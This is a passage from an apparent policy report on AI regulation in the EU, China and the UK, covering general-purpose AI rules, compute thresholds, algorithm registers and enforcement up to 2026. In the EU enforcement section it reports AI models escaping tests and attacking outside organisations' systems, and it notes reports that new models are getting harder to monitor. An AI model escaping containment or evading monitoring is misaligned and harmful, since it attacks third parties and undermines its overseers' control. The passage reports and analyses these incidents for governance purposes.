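The other argument was about cost. The Commission had estimated that compliance would cost €9,000 to €14,500 for an average high-risk system, including verification. The draft listed 21 high-risk uses, so a developer that assessed its model separately for each would have paid roughly €190,000 to €300,000. This is a crude figure, and a model like GPT-3 would have been harder to assess than an average system. OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $1 billion, could have afforded even several times as much, but such a cost would probably have stopped volunteers such as EleutherAI, who gave their models away.

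Opponents replied that the exemption moved the costs to companies less able to bear them. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that leaving general-purpose systems out of the act could stifle innovation. Companies that built on the models would be fully responsible for them and have no redress against the developers. Mozilla had a similar concern about small companies.

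Like the Stanford study of foundation models, the Future of Life Institute (2022) warned that one flaw could spread widely. A bias against Muslims, for example, could turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and small companies would discover it only by experimenting. The institute also thought waiting was risky because companies can apply software to new areas much faster than the EU can pass new laws. It argued that the act should therefore cover general-purpose systems by default (quoted in Open Future, *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI*, 2022).

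The comparison with steel also has a weakness. A bridge builder can test steel against a published grade, and the steel stays the same after delivery. A company that used GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service could test its outputs but not examine its parameters or training data. OpenAI could also change the model after the company finished its assessment. A contract might have dealt with both problems, but a start-up would have had little power to negotiate one.

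The argument from use holds for only some duties. A court or its supplier has to decide how a judge will check the tool's suggestions, but only the developer can describe the original training data or correct a fault in the underlying model. Exempting developers from every duty, including the duty to supply information, was therefore hard to defend.

### France changes course

France took over the presidency in January 2022. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. These would have applied to any general-purpose system that could be used as a high-risk system or as part of one.

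The developer of such a system would have had to manage its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. It would also have had to assess its own compliance, keep the documents for ten years, and give information to companies that built high-risk products on its system, subject to protection for trade secrets. France left out the requirements for automatic logs, human oversight and a quality management system. Leaving out human oversight, at least, was sensible, because oversight depends on the final use.

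The high-risk rules referred to a system's intended purpose, but general-purpose systems had no specific one. France therefore added an instruction that developers should read "intended purpose" in those rules as the system's "possible use" in high-risk settings. This created a new difficulty, because the rules required training data to suit the system's purpose. GPT-3's training data would have had to be suitable for grading students, assessing asylum claims, and every other use on the high-risk list.

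A developer could avoid all these duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A developer that found a statistically significant trend of misuse had to take all necessary measures to stop it. Almost anyone could have foreseen some misuse of GPT-3, so a strict regulator would have accepted hardly any exclusions, while a lenient one might have accepted a sentence in the terms of service, which would have left the new duties with little effect.

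France also exempted small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. This helped volunteers and start-ups, but small companies can also build powerful models. Anthropic, for example, had fewer than 250 staff in 2022 and would probably have been exempt.

France justified the changes mostly in terms of fairness between companies. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022), dated three days after the draft, says the changes were meant to share responsibilities fairly and create a level playing field. It does not mention dangerous abilities in the models themselves. France also left general-purpose AI off its list of the main issues that still needed work, although the topic became one of the hardest in the final negotiations.

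### The law after ChatGPT

EU governments agreed on a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They still planned to apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would decide how to do this once it had carried out a consultation and an impact assessment.

ChatGPT made the issue much harder to postpone. In April 2023, researchers led by the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute argued in a brief that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and must not be exempt. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. In June, Parliament voted for separate duties for developers of foundation models. But in November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. By then, France had reversed its position of May 2022 and had a promising developer of its own,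 the start-up Mistral.

Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023. They gave up the attempt to find a purpose for general-purpose AI and wrote separate rules for the general-purpose model, the trained core that companies build into their products. The developer of any such model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
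- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

*Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from the last days of the talks, would have applied only some of the duties to models that developers published in full under an open-source licence. The final law also exempts such models from the first two duties, but not from the rules on copyright and training content.

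Developers have further duties if a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning its abilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

In the court tool example, the small company is still the provider of a high-risk system, but OpenAI would now have to explain the model's abilities and limits to the company. The final law also kept part of Slovenia's approach, because a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of that system.

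### GPT-3 and the threshold

The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, about 32 times the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI would have had to train GPT-3 on about 9.5 trillion tokens, instead of 300 billion, to cross that threshold. Microsoft and NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter model of October 2021 took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a twelfth of the threshold. Even if the final law had been in force in 2021, its strictest rules would probably not have covered any model on the market.

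The basic duties would have covered GPT-3. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video from text. GPT-3 took about three times that amount. As a rule of thumb under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GPT-3, a third is about 10²³ FLOP, far more than a small company would use to fine-tune it on old judgments.

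A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while nobody can list all of a model's uses even after its release. However, developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold will miss some capable models. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk.

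### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the developers, could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict sales. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

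The AI Office immediately had urgent work. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese news service Yicai.

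The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

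By October the Office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

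Campaigners and some members of Parliament want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. A scientific panel already advises the Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the Cambridge submission of August 2021 with five others, chairs the panel.

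On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case may depend on the research exemption, which appeared in an early version in the Slovenian text. Both break-ins happened during testing, and legal experts doubt that the act covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the experts are right, the AI Office can supervise the models a laboratory sells in Europe but has much less power over a newer model still in testing, even if that model has already attacked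 someone else's computers.

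## China's rules on recommendation algorithms, 2021

China completed binding national rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, when EU governments had compromise wording for only the first few articles of the AI Act. Recommendation algorithms decide which video, article, product or delivery order an app shows someone next. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released a draft on 27 August, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The CAC took comments until 26 September. Four agencies issued the final Provisions on 31 December, effective 1 March 2022.

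The last stage took four months, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Chinese agencies can issue such rules without a legislative vote. The Provisions also covered much less than the AI Act, and the CAC had been working on the subject since at least 2019.

### A quarrel over a news app

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) begins with Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied the same month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised.

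The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for putting a story on the front page. On Toutiao, a program made that decision, choosing stories according to each reader's interests. The CAC made its first general attempt to address this in December 2019, when it told platforms to promote "positive" content in their recommendations and lists of popular topics, but it gave little detail.

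The pandemic slowed this work in the first half of 2020. That December, the party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of subjects for new laws by 2025. The CAC then consulted outside lawyers, engineers and companies. According to Sheehan, more than 100 experts may advise on a single Chinese regulation.

By then the government was also acting against the large internet companies. In November 2020 it stopped the share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma had criticised financial regulators. In 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) and the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for abusing their market power. The same regulator co-signed the final Provisions, which added an article against using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Sheehan thinks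 the regulator probably asked for that article.

### Whom the Provisions covered

Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated the final text in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* and listed the main changes since August. The Provisions applied to anyone who used certain algorithms to provide online information services in mainland China. They named five types: algorithms that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. They covered video feeds, search engines and programs that assign meal deliveries to couriers, though the text does not use the phrase "artificial intelligence".

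The longest set of duties concerned content. Companies had to "uphold mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy", and display suitable material on front pages, in pop-up windows and in lists of popular searches. They also had to provide a way for staff to intervene manually. If they found illegal information, they had to stop its spread, keep records and report it to the authorities. Only companies with a licence could offer news, and they could not generate fake news or carry news from outlets the state had not approved.

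The Provisions also barred companies from using algorithms to manipulate lists of popular topics or influence public opinion online. A platform that removed a scandal about one of its investors from its list would have broken this rule. But platforms still had to fill these lists with what the state considered mainstream, so the Provisions did not make them neutral.

### Users, couriers and prices

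The rules required companies to explain to users in general terms how their recommendations worked. Users had to be able to turn off recommendations or choose ones that ignored their personal characteristics, and to delete individual "tags", such as an interest in expensive handbags. If an algorithm had a major effect on someone's rights or interests, the company had to give that person an explanation. Companies could not design algorithms that led users into addiction or excessive spending.

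The Provisions required companies that dispatch work to protect couriers' pay and rest and to improve the algorithms that set their orders, hours and rewards. Advisers who worked on the Provisions told Sheehan that the text mentioned workers because of a magazine article. In September 2020 *Renwu* described how the algorithms of Meituan and its rival Ele.me set delivery times so short that couriers ran red lights and rode against the traffic to meet them. The two companies controlled 98 percent of a market with about 6 million couriers, and the article caused a public outcry.

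The Provisions did not specify how long a delivery should take, but the companies responded. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan reported that its system now made four estimates of the delivery time and used the longest. It is less clear whether couriers' lives improved. Anecdotal evidence suggests that the work remained exhausting and insecure, and police continued to detain couriers who organised strikes.

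Another article banned "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices based on a customer's habits. The Provisions did not define "unreasonably." A travel site could presumably still offer new customers a discount, but it could not use a regular guest's history of never comparing prices to charge her more for the same room.

Fines under the Provisions ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $16,000). They applied only to breaches of some articles, and only when the company refused to correct the breach or the case was serious. The authorities had to rely on other laws to punish breaches of the articles on workers and prices. Meituan's antitrust fine was more than 34,000 times the maximum fine under the Provisions. For a large platform, the more serious threats were an order to suspend updates or another block in the app stores.

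### The Personal Information Protection Law

One of those other laws was the Personal Information Protection Law, which China's legislature passed on 20 August 2021, a week before the CAC published its draft. It took effect on 1 November. Article 24 deals with automated decisions based on personal data:

- The decisions must be transparent and fair, and must not treat people unreasonably differently on price or other terms.
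- A company that uses them to send people information or advertising must also offer a version that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse.
- Someone whose rights are significantly affected can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

The Provisions overlap with the first two rules, but also let users turn recommendations off completely and control tags. Only the law gives people the right to refuse an automated decision, a right similar to one in the EU's GDPR. The law's penalties also differ greatly from those in the Provisions, with fines for serious breaches of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

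Article 24 would have applied to a Chinese recruiter who used a large language model to reject applicants. The duties would have fallen on the recruiter, as under New York's hiring law, because the recruiter decided how to use the applicants' data. The model's developer would not have had to help the recruiter meet those duties.

### What companies had to file

The Provisions also created a register of algorithms. A company had to file if its service had "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could affect what many people thought or did together. The procedure was simple:

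1. Within ten working days of launching the service, the company submitted its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication.
2. The authorities had 30 working days to check that the file was complete. They then issued a number and published the entry.
3. The company displayed the number on its website or app, with a link to the entry.

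The company could therefore launch first and file afterwards. The CAC already ran a similar register for blockchain services, and Chinese authorities register many other things, including the colour of each car. Sheehan found two possible sources for the idea of registering algorithms. A Chinese law professor had proposed it in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through a search advertisement. An adviser on the Provisions had pointed to New York City's list of the algorithms its agencies use.

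The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022, including some from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found them almost empty of useful detail. The entry for the popular searches on Weibo, a social network, amounts to this formula:

H = (S + D + P) × R

H is a topic's rank score, S measures how much people search for it, D how much they discuss it, P how widely it spreads, and R is a coefficient for the interaction rate. Most of this would have been easy to guess. The entry gives no values, and readers cannot tell from it whether Weibo's staff removed a topic by hand.

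The regulator received more information. Sheehan and Du studied screenshots in the register's user manual and found that companies had to name every training dataset and its source, say whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal data, and upload a security self-assessment. They did not have to hand over the code. Officials may not have understood everything they received, since ByteDance's staff reportedly had to explain their algorithms to the CAC with metaphors.

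### Control of information or protection of users?

Some observers see the Provisions mainly as censorship, and others mainly as consumer protection. The CAC's explanation, which CSIS has translated, supports both readings because it lists ideological security, social fairness and internet users' rights among the things at risk.

The history suggests that the rules were meant more to control information than to protect consumers. The process began because officials feared losing control over the news, and the regulator in charge was created to police online content. Companies had to file according to their influence over public opinion, so a program that cheated customers without influencing opinion did not strictly need an entry. Toner and colleagues note that the final text dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", one of the draft's clearer protections for individuals.

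The text of the rules supports the second reading. It includes an off switch for recommendations, a rule on hotel prices and rest for couriers, none of which censorship requires, and the final version added protection for elderly users against fraud. CSIS's *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary, described the off switch as a global precedent that met users' actual needs. The EU's Digital Services Act began requiring the largest platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling only in August 2023.

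Both readings are partly right. According to Sheehan, the rules on content came first, and regulators added rights for users and workers when the public, academics and other agencies asked for them. The resulting rules protect people from companies but do little to protect them from the state. A user can turn off ByteDance's personalised videos, but the list of popular topics she still sees must follow the official line.

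### Chinese language models in 2021

Huawei and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had both announced language models larger than GPT-3 before the CAC published its draft. The Provisions covered algorithms that generate content, so they could have applied to a product built on one of these models. A company that put such a model into a public question-and-answer app would have had to keep illegal content out and label unmarked synthetic text before spreading it further. It would probably also have had to file details of the algorithm with the CAC.

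This was broader than the European draft in one respect, because it covered the app even if its intended purpose was not on a list of high-risk uses. But the duties applied only once a provider offered a service to users. A laboratory that only published a paper could train a model of any size without telling the CAC, filing anything or testing the model for dangerous abilities. No binding Chinese rule of 2021 dealt with the training of large models. In non-binding ethical norms published in September, a committee under the science ministry asked researchers to keep AI under human control.

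### From recommendations to generative AI

The CAC soon used the register for synthetic media. The original worry was face-swapping, which became a public issue in February 2019 when someone put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a television drama. In 2020 the internet company Tencent, which hoped to sell AI-generated content, proposed the milder term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes". Regulators adopted the term and Tencent's broad definition, which included text, so Tencent may have helped bring more of its own business under the rules.

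The agencies signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules require labels on synthetic content that could mislead people, and checks on what users type and what the system produces. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that companies must register whether they supply the technology to others or serve the public themselves. Baidu, for example, has one entry for its chatbot and another for the model it sells to businesses. China thus placed a direct duty on suppliers of general models before the EU did, though the duty was mainly to register and assess security.

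After the rules on generative AI of July 2023, the CAC in practice added a second, much stricter filing for chatbots and other services offered to the public. The text of the rules had referred companies back to the filing procedure in the Provisions, which suggested little would change. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes how a company gives officials test accounts before release. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. A draft standard of October 2023 set a target of acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts, on subjects such as politics and race.

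Scholars disagree about whether to call this filing process registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports that lawyers have seen many firms only need to register their assessments, while Sheehan compares the process to licensing. Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better, because a company cannot launch one without completing the filing. The lawyers expected the tests to focus on content. The 2023 rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, so a laboratory can still develop a powerful model for internal use without this check.

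### The system in 2026

The filing system has grown quickly. Bit Wise gives a total of 190 generative models in August 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications use a filed model through an API or similar connection and need only register with a local office. They must display the model's name and number, so users and officials can trace a product to its supplier.

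According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), the original algorithm register closed on 9 November 2026. One website now handles filings for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services.

Regulators keep adding rules for particular products. Latham & Watkins reports that measures on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* describes a draft on digital virtual humans that would again require companies to file their algorithms.

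The problems of 2021 persist. In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of practices that delivery, ride-hailing and shopping platforms should avoid. Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026) reports that officials met the platforms on 3 February and told them to apply the list. In May, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), the CAC reported progress but promised more action against unfair prices, discriminatory allocation of orders and excessive penalties for couriers.

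In July 2026 the CAC proposed revising the general internet regulation on which the Provisions partly rest. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) summarises a new section on AI. The section would bar companies from forcing people to use AI-based services and from using algorithms to disrupt public opinion, and would require them to do more to protect platform workers. It also calls for a stronger response to the larger safety risks of AI, which the 2021 Provisions did not cover.

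## The United Kingdom's strategy and the international agreements

In the autumn of 2021, while China was finishing its rules on recommendation algorithms, the British government was still deciding whether it wanted any rules specifically for AI. In its National AI Strategy of 22 September, it reopened the question but did not settle it. The strategy also included an unusual passage on the danger of a future general AI that did not do what people wanted. Between June 2020 and November 2021, governments started or approved four international projects on AI. Neither the strategy nor these projects placed a duty on companies that built general models.

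### The position of 2018

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators should decide what their own sectors needed. The UK government accepted this in June in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). In December 2020, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Lords again warned against cross-cutting regulation.

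A British bank that used AI to score loan applicants therefore already had to follow several sets of rules. The Information Commissioner's Office enforced data protection law, the Equality Act prohibited discrimination, and the Financial Conduct Authority expected firms to treat customers fairly. Fairness meant something different under each. No regulator was specifically responsible for a model like GPT-3 before someone put it to use.

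The pressure for a new plan came mainly from the AI Council, a group of outside experts that advised ministers. In January 2021 it made 16 recommendations, and its central request was a national strategy.

### Four reasons, four problems and three options

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". Two of its three parts concerned research, skills, computing, investment and the spread of AI through the economy, and the third concerned regulation. Ministers gave four reasons for leaving AI to sector regulators:

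1. The harms of AI are often old harms in a new form, and what counts as AI keeps changing, so it is hard to say where an AI law should begin and end.
2. Uses of AI are complicated, and someone will have to work out the details for each use whatever the general law says.
3. Regulators had already begun to respond, and could deal with individual harms faster than the government could agree on one regime for every sector.
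4. AI was arriving together with other changes, such as the power of large platforms. A regulator that looks at a particular use can deal with all of them at once.

The first reason was strong, because a law limited to AI might have missed, for example, Ofqual's exam formula. The second is weaker for general models, because a flaw such as GPT-3's bias against Muslims is not confined to one use.

The government also admitted four problems with its approach:

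- Different sectors could make confusing or contradictory demands.
- Regulators' responsibilities could overlap, and some issues could fall between them.
- Officials might rely too heavily on existing general laws, such as data protection, although many AI systems use no personal data.
- International bodies and standards organisations could overtake a national effort.

The second problem describes the position of GPT-3's developer quite well, though the government was writing about AI in general. It listed three main options for a white paper, which it promised for early 2022:

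1. Remove existing rules that hold back innovation without good reason.
2. Keep the sector-based approach and give regulators more freedom to act within their own fields.
3. Add principles or rules for AI across all sectors, to make the regulators more consistent.

The third option was the only one that could easily have led to something like the EU's law. But its stated aim was to supplement the work of sector regulators, so it would not necessarily have made anyone responsible for a general model. The government said it might consider other options too.

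The strategy used the phrase "frontier AI" two years before it became common in policy. The phrase appeared in a plan for public research funding meant to help Britain lead in developing such AI.

### The passage on general intelligence

The UK government stated in its strategy that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the "unforeseeable changes" such a system would bring. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, and it is "non-aligned" if it pursues aims that people do not share. In an earlier chapter, the government noted that since the 1950s researchers had been promising dramatic progress within about 20 years. It still considered watching how the technology developed "critical", and it said that worry about AI safety was not confined to the fringes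 of the field.

Ministers made several promises on the subject:

- The Office for AI, the government's AI policy team, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks. This would include checking whether the government had enough technical expertise.
- The government would monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way, much as Whittlestone and Clark had proposed the month before.
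- Within six to twelve months, it would set up teams to look further ahead and make officials more aware of AI safety.
- Over a longer period, it would work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks.

These promises came with no budget or new legal power. To address the risk from "a small number of potentially concerning actors", the government pointed to the National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022. The act requires a buyer to notify the government before taking more than a quarter of a company in certain sensitive fields. These include AI, but only if the company develops it for advanced robotics, cyber security, or identifying and tracking people, objects or events. The buyer of a laboratory that worked only on text might not have had to notify the government, although ministers could still choose to review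 the sale.

The act also dealt with who owned a company, and gave ministers no say over which models the company trained. This mattered in Britain because DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was in London. The strategy praised DeepMind's protein-folding system, AlphaFold. In December 2021, less than three months after the strategy came out, DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Training it took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula, more than GPT-3 took. DeepMind had no legal duty to tell the Office for AI about the model.

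### A chart of training compute

The best evidence for watching AI closely was in another chapter, on Britain's shortage of computing power. There the government reproduced an OpenAI chart of the compute used to train well-known AI systems. Until about 2012 this had doubled roughly every two years. After that, it doubled every 3.4 months. The growth over a given period is:

G = 2^(t / d)

G is the factor by which compute grows, t is the length of the period and d is the doubling time. Compute grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year at the old rate and about 11.5 a year at the new one. Over five years, the factors are about 6 and about 200,000.

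This trend was too steep to last, and it had slowed before the strategy came out. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, was one of the largest systems in OpenAI's count. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run of May 2020 would have been more than 500 times as big as AlphaGo Zero's. By OpenAI's estimates, GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. An official who extrapolated the trend would have greatly overestimated the growth in compute, which is a good argument for measuring progress regularly.

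The government used the chart to argue that researchers needed better access to computers, and it promised a study of the country's needs. It did not connect the chart with its worries about AGI. It wrote that its first focus was the effects of existing systems and that AGI was a long-term matter. GPT-3 did not fit neatly into either category, because it already existed but was worrying mainly because of what its successors might do.

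### What had happened by the end of 2022

The government kept several of its smaller promises. In November 2021 it published a standard for how public bodies should explain the algorithms they use, and in December it published a plan to build a British AI auditing industry. A hub to coordinate work on technical standards opened in October 2022.

In July 2022 ministers published a shorter policy paper in place of the white paper expected early that year. It set out six principles on matters such as safety, fairness and responsibility. Existing regulators would apply them, at first without any new law. This approach combined the second option with a mild form of the third. Britain had three prime ministers that year, which probably contributed to the delay.

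The British government had done much less in public about long-term risk by the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, although it had recognised the problem in writing 14 months earlier. Officials may have assessed the risk in private, but at the end of 2022 no British public body was known to be testing general models for dangerous abilities, and the government published no regular measurements of AI progress.

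### From the strategy to the AI Security Institute

The white paper finally came out on 29 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4. It set out five principles for regulators but proposed no new duties for companies. The government thought it was too early to regulate foundation models specifically. A year later, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response* (2024) to a Lords report on large language models, ministers compared the change these models would bring to the invention of the internet, and gave this potential as the reason for their "pro-innovation" approach.

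The white paper followed directly from the strategy, which had promised one and set out options for it. The AI Safety Institute's link to the strategy is less clear. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. At first it was meant as much to build British abilities in the technology as to make it safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned publicly about a race to build AGI, became its chair in June and hired researchers from leading laboratories and universities. In November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

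The institute does much of what the government promised in 2021. It gives ministers in-house technical advice and measures what new models can do. However, there is little evidence that the government created it to carry out the strategy, and the money came only after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The strategy probably contributed little beyond making long-term AI risk a respectable subject for civil servants.

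Officials' thinking had also changed. In a later paper on frontier AI, the UK government pointed out that a model could be "disruptive, beneficial, powerful, or risky without being an AGI", because the risk comes from what a model can do and how people use it. The government no longer had to decide whether a system like GPT-3 was AGI before worrying about it.

### British law in 2026

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models but has not introduced a dedicated bill. The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in October that the institute now has more than 100 technical specialists and that the country could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own systems (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

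The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The government still has no general power to demand access to a model or stop its release, and developers have no general duty to report incidents. The AI Security Institute tests models with companies' permission. It is not a regulator, so a company that disagrees with its findings can release the model anyway.

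*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports Narayan's claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. Narayan gave this as a reason not to hurry, saying he did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer, replied that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed text may have to pay the owners damages, but that is different from a ban. British copyright law also doesn't stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in London.

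In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would consider using another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI, including AI that escapes human control. It tabled an amendment on 19 October, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

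Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains how this could affect developers. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer, wherever it was based, could count as one of the company's critical suppliers. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose penalties. This is an indirect way to regulate a developer, because the power depends on who its customers are, but it would still go further than anything the government proposed in 2021.

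Smith's main objection is that Britain has no general-model developer of its own and needs fast access to foreign models. No such developer is British-owned, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7 percent of model releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11 percent in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7 percent. The four-percentage-point gap is a better guide to the share of releases such a law might delay or prevent, but only a rough one, because the EU also has stricter rules on large platforms.

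The government based its position in December on the same fear. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed an AI law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also opposed compulsory independent testing before release. Officials worried that the institute might even lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

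Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is too strong. California has one, and the EU can already demand documents from the same companies and restrict their sales. Britain does have less to bargain with, since its market is much smaller than the EU's. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he is content for now with oversight by sector, which was the policy in 2018.

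### Four projects among governments

Ministers admitted in 2021 that international work might overtake their own. Four international projects were then under way, in addition to the OECD principles of 2019.

| Project | Who took part | What governments had to do | Effect on developers of general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, June 2020 | 14 countries and the EU at first, including Britain, the United States and India | Support the OECD principles and contribute to shared research | No duties |
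| Council of Europe feasibility study, December 2020 | The Council's 47 members at the time, with observers such as the United States | Nothing, until the treaty that followed | No duties; under the treaty, only through each country's own measures |
| Trade and Technology Council, September 2021 | The United States and the EU | Consult each other and carry out joint projects | No duties |
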